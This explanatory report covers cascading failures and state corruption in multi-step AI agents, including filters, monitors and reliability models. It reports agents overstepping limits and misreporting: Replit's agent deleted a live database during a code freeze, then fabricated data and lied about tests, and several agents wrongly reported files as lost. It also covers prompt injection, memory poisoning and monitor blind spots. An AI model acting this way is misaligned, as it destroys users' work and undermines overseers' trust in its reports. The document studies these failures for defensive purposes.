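# Cascading failures and state corruption in multi-step AI agents, and why they occur without harmful model output

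## How a multi-step agent works and where it keeps its state

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop: the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. People use agents to write software, operate websites and handle correspondence, often over many steps. On long tasks an agent can delete data, repeat a payment, ignore a limit the user set, or run for days and produce nothing, even if no sentence the model wrote is harmful. These failures come from how the steps connect. An early mistake enters the record that later steps rely on, or the record of what the user allowed becomes wrong, and the agent then acts reasonably on false information. Engineers call these problems cascading failures and state corruption.

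A language model by itself only continues text. It cannot open a folder, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, called the *harness*, builds the prompt, carries out the actions that the model requests, stores what has happened and determines when to retry or stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses this division to explain why a new harness can improve an agent even when the model stays the same. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites measurements in which different harnesses for programming agents, all running the same model, differed by up to a factor of 40 in how much text they consumed per solved task.

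### One small task, step by step

Suppose a user with sixty files in their Downloads folder writes, "Sort my Downloads folder. Put invoices in one subfolder and photos in another. Ask before deleting anything." The last sentence is a *side constraint*, a standing instruction about how the agent may do the task. Each action is a *tool call*, a structured request that the model writes and the harness carries out.

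| Step | What the model does | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | Builds the prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions, notes from earlier runs and the user's request |
| 1 | Requests a list of the folder | Checks the request, runs it, adds sixty file names to the prompt |
| 2 | Requests two new subfolders | Creates them and adds a confirmation |
| 3 | Sorts the files by name and requests the moves | Moves the files and adds the results |
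| 4 | Sees `invoice_03.pdf` and `invoice_03 (1).pdf`, takes the second for a duplicate, and requests a question to the user about deleting it | Shows the question, waits, adds the answer "yes" |
| 5 | Requests the deletion | Deletes the file and adds a confirmation |
| 6 | Writes a closing message with no tool call | Ends the loop and shows the message |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its own agent software. A question such as "what files are here?" takes two or three passes through the loop, while reorganizing part of a program and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also checks the length of the accumulated text after each result and shortens the text before the next call if it has passed a threshold.

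GitHub describes the harness of its Copilot agent as purely mechanical. It runs the tools that the model requests and calls the model again, and the model determines when to stop. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a run can also end because someone cancels it or because it reaches its limit on turns or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). When the model ends the run, the harness can detect this only from the absence of a further tool call. GitHub's software therefore uses separate signals for "the agent has stopped" and "the task is complete", and only the first comes reliably at the end of every loop.

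How long an agent's loop runs without human intervention varies widely. In usage data from early 2026 reported by The Decoder, half of all turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds or less, and one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run in August 2026 in which dozens of agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with occasional instructions from a researcher. Everyday delegated work is far less autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined jobs that the company's researchers had given to agents over the previous six months. Among successful jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

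### Four stores and the traffic between them

A model's parameters stay fixed during a run, so anything one step passes to the next must be kept outside them. The *state* of the run is everything that later steps depend on, and Shah and Kathrotia locate it in four stores.

The *working context* is the text that the model can read at a given step: instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved notes and recent results. Shah and Kathrotia also include the cache of intermediate calculations that the server keeps to avoid processing the same text twice. *Session history* is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. *Lasting memory* carries notes into later runs; *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, searchable logs and small databases among its usual forms. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the Downloads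 folder.

These stores can become inconsistent. After step 3 the files are in their new subfolders, but the working context still contains the list from step 1, which puts all sixty in Downloads. The model has to infer from later entries that the list is out of date, which is easy in a six-step task. In the much larger Fermat project, Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped collaborating. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents consulted the tree to choose what to prove next, so they did not have to remember it. Prove2Me also sped up proof checking and let agents search for earlier results, so the success cannot be attributed to the shared record alone.

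State moves between the stores at specific points. *Reading a result* brings part of the environment into the working context, as when the harness adds the list of files. *Acting* changes the environment. *Writing to memory* saves information from the run for later use, such as the user's preference for keeping invoices apart from photos. *Compaction* replaces a long working context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. The older text then remains only in the session history, if it is kept at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that each compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. *Restoring* returns the state to an earlier point after something has gone wrong. Shah and Kathrotia treat three more movements separately: loading rules and old notes into the prompt, merging entries in memory, and handing part of a task to a second agent.

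They sort transfer failures into three modes. A transfer can admit unchecked content, such as a line in a downloaded invoice that reads like an instruction to the agent. It can also lose content while rewriting it. For example, a summary of the folder task might cover the invoices and photos but omit "ask before deleting".

The remaining mode is incomplete restoration, in which only part of the agent's state is restored. Suppose the harness puts the deleted invoice back on the disk but leaves in the transcript both the note that calls it a duplicate and the user's "yes". The agent may well delete it again. Even removing that text may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of openly available models in which the prompt no longer contained the discarded text, but calculations from the abandoned attempt remained in the server's cache. Those leftover calculations changed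 a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. The researchers expect this mainly where a server keeps one session open during and after the abandoned attempt. Restoring the agent's state also doesn't undo an *external effect*, a change outside that state, such as a sent email or a payment.

### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers had terms for these problems long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people often use interchangeably. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

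The two invoices could have come from different suppliers who used the same file name, so that the browser added "(1)" to the second. In that case, the fault is the model's inference at step 4 that files with similar names have identical content. The error is the resulting entry in the working context, which lists the file as a duplicate. The failure comes at step 5, when the user loses an invoice. The agent followed the side constraint, but this didn't prevent the loss, because the user agreed only to delete a duplicate, and that consent rested on the same error as the deletion.

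Many errors never get that far. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system may have redundancy that catches the error, may overwrite the affected part of the state, or may never need that part. If the user had said no, the false entry would have done no damage in that run. They call an error *latent* until something detects it.

What counts as a failure depends on what the agent was supposed to do. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, who carry the three words over to agents, write the specification of a task as

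*S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*)

where *G* is the required outcome, *I* the conditions that must hold along the way, *A* the set of authorized actions and *B* the budget. For the folder, *G* might require that no invoice or photo remain loose in Downloads, *I* that no document get lost, *A* that deletion happen only with consent, and *B* that the agent use at most fifty tool calls. Task completion means only that *G* holds in the final state. Completion within the rules also requires that every single action belong to *A* and that the conditions in *I* hold. The tidy folder with the missing invoice satisfies *G* and violates *I*, so a test that looked only at the outcome would pass it.

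In a real run analyzed by Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was renaming the account when the agent could have searched the staff directory. The error was the agent's belief that the question had reached Alex. The failure was that, after 22 minutes, the repository had not been copied and the account still had the wrong name. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

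The remaining terms build on these three. *Error propagation* occurs when one error carries into later steps of the same run, as the word "duplicate" passed from the model's inference into the question and then into the deletion. *State corruption* occurs when stored state is wrong, out of date or incomplete and later steps treat it as sound, whether or not it has caused harm yet. A *stuck loop* is a series of repeated steps that use resources without bringing the task closer to completion, like those 81 turns of waiting. A *cascade* is the spread of one fault to other agents or systems, which then fail too. For example, an accounting program that adds up the invoice folder would now report too low a total. Propagation becomes a cascade when something incorrect crosses what Avižienis and colleagues call the service interface, where one system hands its results to another. The first system's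 failure then acts as a fault in the second.

### What a content filter reads

A *content filter* is a classifier that blocks text in harmful categories, such as incitement to violence or instructions for making a weapon. It normally checks the model's input, output, or both before the harness acts on the output. A permission check in the harness instead examines the requested action. For example, Anthropic's agent software lets developers attach *hooks*, small programs that can "intercept, modify, or block tool calls before they run", according to Anthropic's documentation.

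In the folder task, a content filter would read file names, a polite question and a request to delete one PDF. None of this falls into a harmful category, and confirming that the PDF really is a duplicate requires checking the disk, because the text alone can't establish it.

A content filter can also cause a failure. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents under one coordinating agent, on questions from two benchmarks for general assistants. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

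A *trajectory monitor* reads an agent's sequence of actions and results, whereas a content filter reads a single text. OpenAI runs classifiers of roughly this kind on GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. They check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior and can halt a task automatically. A trajectory monitor could at least detect that the agent called one invoice a copy of another without opening either.

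## Why a run can do harm when no single output is harmful

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, tried Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into "anuraag_xyz project". Soon the old folder was empty, Gupta could not find the new one, and the agent apologized for destroying the files. Gupta later found the files, although the story spread as an example of an agent deleting a person's work through a series of ordinary commands.

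### The Gemini CLI run, command by command

The agent noted that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving everything into it. It then ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The two dots stand for the parent folder, so the new folder should have appeared next to the old one.

The agent then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk matches files but not subfolders, so the agent moved the subfolders separately. According to *Remediation*, engineer Vanlightly's commentary based on the transcript, the agent then listed the old folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete. When Gupta asked it to undo the moves, it could not find anything to move back.

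WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the explanation that Gupta first published. The `mkdir` command failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded. Because the destination didn't exist, each `move` renamed a file to "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the previous file given that name, so only the last file survived.

This is partly correct, since the Windows `move` command both moves and renames files. According to tldr's *move*, a short guide to the command, a file goes into the destination if that is an existing folder; otherwise the destination becomes its new name. People run into this without AI. In *From being moved to being renamed* (2025), a post on a Windows forum, someone working in the Pictures folder typed `move "useful dos commands".* desktop`, but Pictures had no subfolder called Desktop. Windows reported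 "1 file(s) moved", and the document seemed to vanish, presumably because Windows had renamed it "desktop".

The overwriting is much more doubtful. Microsoft documents that `move` prompts for confirmation before replacing an existing file, unless it runs from a batch script or someone has turned the prompt off. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, two commenters said that `move` with an asterisk stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" if the destination folder doesn't exist. Another insisted that `move` creates the folder.

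PowerShell, a newer Windows command line, treats `move` as shorthand for a different command, Move-Item. According to older Microsoft documentation, moving several files to a missing folder with this command gives the first file the folder's name, then produces an error and leaves the remaining files where they were. Microsoft's current documentation, *Move-Item*, also describes an error when the target name already exists, unless the user adds an option to force the move. The files would therefore overwrite one another silently only under special conditions, such as when a batch script moves them one at a time. The overwriting should also have left a single file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, but a commenter who checked the transcript saw no such file in the listing.

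Even the claim that `mkdir` failed was a guess. The agent had already lost track of the files when it wrote in its apology that the command "likely failed silently". Gupta wrote the technical analysis with the help of AI and admitted knowing almost nothing about how the Windows command works.

Gupta's correction, posted on GitHub and quoted in the frontpage thread, said that the files were in the root of the C: drive and that the explanations from Gemini and Claude had sent Gupta "down a bad rabbit hole". How the files got there remains unclear. One commenter had guessed that `mkdir` worked and that the two dots pointed somewhere unexpected, which fits the outcome better than overwriting does. Incident records still give the original version. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes a permanent deletion,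 and OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) describes an irreversible loss.

The corrected case is milder but still shows an error propagating through a run. The agent moved files to a place it didn't know about, took the empty source folder as proof of success, and then reported a loss that had not happened. WinBuzzer points to a missing read-after-write check, meaning the agent never looked at the result of `mkdir` before relying on it. Listing the new folder would probably have exposed the problem before any files moved.

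### What a content filter would have seen

A content filter placed over this run would have had the following texts to judge.

| Text from the agent | What it looks like | What its effect or truth depended on |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | Creating a folder | Which folder the two dots stood for |
| `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | Moving files | Whether the destination existed, and where |
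| Separate moves of the subfolders | Moving folders | The same |
| A request to list the old folder | Looking at a folder | Whether "empty" meant moved or lost |
| "I have lost your data" | An apology | Whether the files were in fact lost |

None of these falls into a harmful category, so all of them pass the filter. They would pass a stricter one too, because nothing in the table is a delete command and anyone tidying a computer might type the first two lines.

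A filter judges text, but the effect of a command also depends on the state of the system when the command runs. In runs like this one, the text does not include the part of the state that matters. Two runs can therefore contain identical text and have different effects, and a filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish them.

The forum user's command is a simple example of how an action's effect depends on state. If the Pictures folder had contained a subfolder called Desktop, the same command would have moved the document into it. In a similar case, a commenter in the frontpage thread says Claude mistakenly deleted a program's main source file, noticed, and restored it with an undo command in the project's version control, the software that keeps earlier copies. This worked because the user had told Claude to save a version after every terminal command. Without that saved version,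 the same deletion might have been permanent.

State also includes what the user wants. The same commenter asked Claude to remove one function from a file, and it ran `rm` on the whole file. That command would have been right if the commenter had asked to remove the file.

A filter can't tell harmful runs from harmless ones if it reads the same thing in both. Let *x* be everything the filter reads, and let *p* be the share of runs containing *x* that end in harm. Passing *x* misses all the harmful runs, a share *p*, and blocking *x* stops all the harmless ones, a share 1 − *p*. No rule that reads only *x* can have an error rate on those runs below the smaller of these two numbers. Suppose a filter reads only a cleanup command, and one in 200 runs with that command destroys something valuable. The filter must either miss that run or block the other 199, and better training won't change this.

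The claim that the decisive state is missing from the text has to be checked case by case. It is false whenever the danger is visible in the command or its results.

### Is a delete command itself harmful?

One reply is that a request to delete something is a dangerous output, so a filter should simply count it as harmful. There is sense in this. Suppose a missed loss costs *M* and a needless interruption costs *B*. Blocking is then worthwhile when

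*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If a loss is a thousand times as bad as an interruption, the threshold for blocking a command is a loss in about one run in a thousand. Blocking the cleanup command above would therefore be right, even though 199 of every 200 interruptions would be unnecessary. A commenter in the frontpage thread follows a similar policy, using a Claude Code setting that denies every command beginning with `rm`.

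A rule of this kind is a permission check, and it leaves gaps. It would not have affected the Gemini run. Another commenter's agent, told to fix a commit that included unrelated files, ran `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which discards the latest commit and any uncommitted changes, and the commenter had to recover the work from the version history. An agent can destroy a file by overwriting it, renaming it or restoring an older copy over it, all of which are routine operations in programming.

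Asking the user before every deletion helps only if the user can tell what the command will do, which can be hard. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a report from a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the logged command names one folder on the user's Desktop. But the output is about 95 kilobytes of mostly "access denied" messages for files elsewhere on the C: drive, which Windows prints when a command works through a whole disk and reaches protected files. The user had to reinstall Windows.

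*[Windows] Agent Shell* documents a run on July 28, 2026, in which the agent tried to remove a temporary folder. The command ran for 41 seconds and produced errors from all over the D: drive, but the temporary folder was still there at the end.

Both users attribute the deletion to mishandled quotation marks. The agent passed its command through a second program, `cmd`, which interprets a backslash next to a quotation mark differently from the first program. As a result, the folder's path was split and the deletion started from the root of the drive. This is the users' own diagnosis, but it fits the logs well, since deleting one small folder takes an instant. A person asked to approve either command would have seen the name of one dispensable folder and reasonably agreed.

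A rule written by someone who knew the quirk could have rejected both commands from their text alone, because both contain the same risky combination of backslash and quotation mark. The general argument therefore doesn't apply here. Content filters don't catch this combination because they check for other things.

### Reading actions and whole runs

A stronger reply is to let the filter read more. A *guard model*, a second language model that judges a proposed action before the harness carries it out, can read the command together with the user's request. A trajectory monitor can read everything up to that point, including results. A checker that reads more can tell more runs apart, which lowers its unavoidable error.

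In Gupta's case, a trajectory monitor could have detected that the agent was about to move files into a folder it had never inspected. In the Cursor run of July 2026, error messages from unrelated folders were a clear sign of trouble. A monitor could have halted the deletion partway if it had read those messages as they appeared, but it would have been 41 seconds too late if it had waited for each command to finish.

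These checkers are limited as much by what they look for as by how much they read. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-6 Astra look for unauthorized behavior, but Gupta had authorized everything the Gemini agent set out to do. The one visible warning was that the agent's commands pointed to the parent folder, even though it said its security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder. A rule against leaving the project folder would have caught the first of these commands, but it would also have blocked the task, since Gupta's request required going outside that folder.

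Reading more text doesn't help when the results are false. *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes a search tool that returns "0 results" whenever the agent gives it the full path of a file. The agent concludes that a function doesn't exist and starts damaging code that was fine.

If the function really were absent, the trajectory up to that point could be identical word for word, with the same request, the same search and the same result of zero. Writing the function afresh would then be correct instead of destructive. A trajectory monitor can't distinguish the two runs because it has no more information than the agent had. A checker could distinguish them by inspecting the file again in a different way, but it would then be doing more than reading text. The argument about filters doesn't rule out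 such a checker, but it does show that the checker needs access to the state that decides the outcome.

The value of a monitor also depends on its *detection rate*, the share of harmful runs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless runs it flags. Accidents are rare compared with ordinary work, so even a low false-alarm rate tends to produce more false alarms than real ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, 50 do unintended harm. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones would catch 45 of the 50 but also flag about 498 harmless runs. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real, and a person used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

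Checking each action separately makes this harder. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per action, and alarms that are independent of one another, a run of 50 actions has a chance of

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39

of stopping at least once for no reason. An unnecessary stop isn't always harmless either, as with the Magentic-One runs that a provider's content filter ended early.

A monitor's score on attacks is a poor predictor of how well it detects accidents. An attacker has to put an instruction somewhere, and the monitor can look for it. When an agent acts on a false belief instead, the request is legitimate, the plan suits the request, and every step follows from the one before, so the monitor has to detect that an assumption lacks evidence. A useful test would therefore include runs with no attacker, pair harmful runs with similar-looking harmless ones, and report how often the monitor flags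 each.

### When the agent breaks a rule

In some of the best-known incidents, though, an agent disobeyed instructions. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur using it, had told it not to touch anything. WinBuzzer adds that the agent invented data and lied about its tests. This looks much less like an honest mistake than the folder case does, and it would be wrong to explain both the same way.

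The argument about content filters still holds in this incident. A command that deletes a database is the same text during a freeze as it was the day before. The freeze is part of the state because it changes what the user currently allows, and a filter that sees only the command can't take it into account. A trajectory monitor has a better chance here than in the Gemini case because it can compare the command with the freeze instruction, provided that the instruction is still in the text it reads. Rule-breaking is therefore a more promising target for monitors than false belief.

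The fact that an agent broke a rule also doesn't show that it meant to. The instruction may have dropped out of the working context, or the model may have misjudged what its command would do. The deletion at the company PocketOS, which a later section covers, raises the same question.

The agents' own accounts can't establish what happened. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but the restoration then worked, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. The Gemini agent said it had lost files that were still on the C: drive. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, another post on Google's forum, the user Saw_Moe quotes an agent that accepts blame for wiping a whole web application while trying to remove one conflicting folder. The agent's statement is the only account of the cause.

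Commenters on the Gemini case disagreed about how much such confessions are worth. Some argued that a model asked to explain itself merely composes something plausible. Others replied that it can at least reread a long transcript faster than a person, so it may find the step where things went wrong. Both can be right, because a confession can direct an investigator to a line in the log, but the investigator still has to check the confession against the log.

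### Misuse, injection and deliberate misbehavior

The same deletion can happen in different ways. The table uses the Downloads folder example from the previous section, where the agent mistook one of two invoices for a duplicate.

| Kind of harm | Where the harmful aim comes from | The lost invoice | Where evidence may be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A user has the agent destroy an invoice that someone else needs | In the request, if it reveals the purpose |
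| Prompt injection | An outsider who plants text for the agent to read | A line hidden in a downloaded PDF tells the agent to delete the invoice | In the planted text |
| Deliberate misbehavior | The agent | The agent knows that the user wants the invoice, deletes it and conceals this | In conflicts between its reasoning, actions and reports |
| Failure through false state | Nobody | The agent believes that the invoice is a duplicate | In the files themselves |

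Asking what the agent would have done if it had known the true state can help tell these cases apart. An agent acting on a false belief would have kept both PDFs if it had been shown that they differed. An agent serving a malicious user, or one with its own reasons for deleting the invoice, would have deleted it anyway. Investigators can sometimes test this by restoring the starting point, correcting the one false entry and repeating the run several times, since a model may choose differently on each attempt.

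Prompt injection only partly fits this pattern. A planted line may give an order, or it may state a falsehood, such as that the second invoice is an exact copy of the first. If it states a falsehood, the agent again acts in good faith on false state, and correcting the state would prevent the harm. The failure then develops as it would after an accident, although its origin is malicious. An attacker can also plant the falsehood in persistent memory, so that the harm occurs in a later run whose request contains nothing suspicious.

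The best-known industry list of agent risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, reflects this overlap. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, released it on December 10, 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The eighth entry, ASI08, is Cascading Failures, which OWASP illustrates on its site with the line "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact".

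Fainstein's *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection* quotes a fuller definition, in which a single fault (a hallucination, malicious input, corrupted tool or poisoned memory) spreads across autonomous agents and compounds into harm to the whole system. Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an early public draft, gives nearly the same list of origins. ASI08 thus covers both accidental and malicious faults, so a hallucinated file name and a planted one belong to the same entry if they spread in the same way.

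By that definition, ASI08 covers spread from one agent to another, which is what this report calls a cascade. The Gemini run falls outside it because only one agent was involved, however many steps the error passed through. OWASP places the Replit deletion under a different entry, ASI10 (Rogue Agents), which it associates with misalignment and concealment. That classification implies a judgment about the agent's intent, but the agent's statements to Lemkin are too unreliable to confirm or refute it.

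## How one error spreads through a long run

In the Gemini run, every command after the first relied on a folder that the agent had never looked at. A longer task has more steps at which a mistake like this can happen, and more later steps for it to affect. The simplest estimate of the risk treats the steps as independent. If each step goes right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

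*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete only 37% of tasks with 100 steps. If sorting the Downloads folder takes one decision for each of the sixty files, the agent would sort all of them correctly 55% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The longest task that an agent completes with probability *s* has a length of

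*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. At even odds, that is 69 steps for an agent with 99% reliability and 693 for one with 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of short questions, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The formula assumes that reliability stays the same throughout, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Each assumption fails in at least some settings, but the formula fitted early data on agents surprisingly well.

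### The half-life of an agent

METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, assembled 170 mostly technical tasks, estimated how long each takes a person, and recorded how often agents completed them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analyzed these results, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Ord assumed a constant *hazard*, meaning that an agent still on track always has the same chance of failing in the next minute. The success rate then halves each time task length increases by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay.

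If the hazard is constant, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99% success, the predicted ratio is about 1/70, which for this agent means tasks less than a minute long. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

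A constant hazard fitted people's results less well. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but more than 20% succeeded. People may be better at correcting mistakes, although Ord notes that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a re-analysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

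*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *c* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over time when *k* is smaller. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Read literally, these estimates mean an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

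But Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because they mix changes within a task with differences between tasks. Suppose that each step is 99.9% reliable in half of all tasks and 95% reliable in the other half. Then 49% of runs would fail in the first fifty steps, but only 11% of the remaining runs would fail in the next fifty, because most runs at the hard tasks would already have failed. The hazard would seem to fall even though it is constant within every task. Real tasks do differ a lot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

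Running each task several times helps distinguish the two explanations. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's repeated runs, and for five strong models the runs suggested a rising one. This interpretation assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length, so Zhao also tested that assumption.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, had to compute a chain of numbers, each from the one before. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. The largest part of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt. When Zhao supplied the correct 24th value and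 asked Qwen for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. These arithmetic exercises involved no tools, but they show that *p* can depend on *n*.

### When earlier errors cause new ones

Reliability can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have been 86%.

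The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong. Accuracy per turn therefore excluded errors carried over from earlier turns, but it still fell as the run went on.

Accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer or because the model was reading its own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, which had more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. Accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose, even in these models. Since the number of turns was the same, the errors must have caused the drop.

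Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suspect it comes from training models to continue text in the most probable way, since another mistake is a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped models without such training, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

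A model that ignores an earlier error in a running sum can add each new number correctly and still end with a wrong sum, because the error was never repaired. An agent on a real task also can't ignore its history, because it needs earlier results to know which files it has already moved.

If reliability declines during a run, success should hold up on short tasks and then fall faster than *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, found roughly this pattern in agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. They lengthened tasks by adding subtasks and collected more than 3,100 runs. Success on operating-system and database tasks held up at first, then collapsed, while success on web tasks collapsed after only a few additions. Simulated robots did much worse when tasks were even slightly longer.

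Self-conditioning is only one possible cause. An agent may also run out of working context or plan a longer task badly. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute a growing share of failures on longer tasks to planning and memory. They used a language model to sort the failures and checked its judgments against a person's on 40 runs.

### What recovery changes

The *p*<sup>*n*</sup> formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because agents often notice their mistakes and fix them. Suppose that at every step the run is either clean or corrupted. A clean run becomes corrupted with probability *e*, the error rate, and a corrupted run becomes clean again with probability *r*, the recovery rate. Let *q* be the long-run share of corrupted steps. Over a long run, the agent enters the corrupted state as often as it leaves it, so (1 − *q*)*e* = *qr*, which gives

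*q* = *e* / (*e* + *r*)

The table compares three agents that each make an error in one clean step out of a hundred.

| Recovery rate *r* | Average duration of an error | Long-run share of corrupted steps | Chance that a 100-step run ends clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 5% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50% | 57% |
| 0 | Permanent | 100% | 37% |

The last row is the *p*<sup>*n*</sup> formula again. The first two agents are equally likely to make an error, but the second spends about ten times as much of a long run working from a false record.

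This calculation is too optimistic in one way, since an agent can't take back a payment by correcting its notes. If a corrupted run also has a 5% chance per step of causing an irreversible external effect, an agent with a recovery rate of 0.2 would repair 80% of its errors before causing such an effect, and one with a rate of 0.01 only 17%. Even the better agent would have a 50% chance of causing irreversible harm within about 360 steps. Recovery lengthens the half-life considerably, from 69 steps when every error is fatal, but the risk still accumulates.

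*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this mixture of outcomes in actual failed runs that contained several errors. The agent repaired some errors, others did no harm, and only some contributed to the failure. Run length also supports the idea that agents can recover. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared attempts by programming agents at 416 tasks that some attempts solved and others didn't. The successful attempts were longer on 63% of these tasks, whereas if extra steps only added risk, the failed attempts at a task would tend to be longer. Pooling all tasks makes failed runs look longer, partly because hard tasks take more steps whatever the outcome.

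### Where errors begin and when they show

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on timing. It covers 1,794 runs by programming agents, of which 1,184 failed. The agents combined seven models with three harnesses and worked on 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, then two people read the failed runs in full and decided the final labels.

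For each failure, the annotators marked three points. The *decisive error* is the mistaken step that determined the outcome. *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent made no successful correction, and the *first visible sign* is the first evidence in the run that something is wrong. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, lock-in by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

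The median gap within a single run was only one step, which leaves less time to intervene than the five-step difference between these medians suggests. About 39% of decisive errors locked in immediately, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

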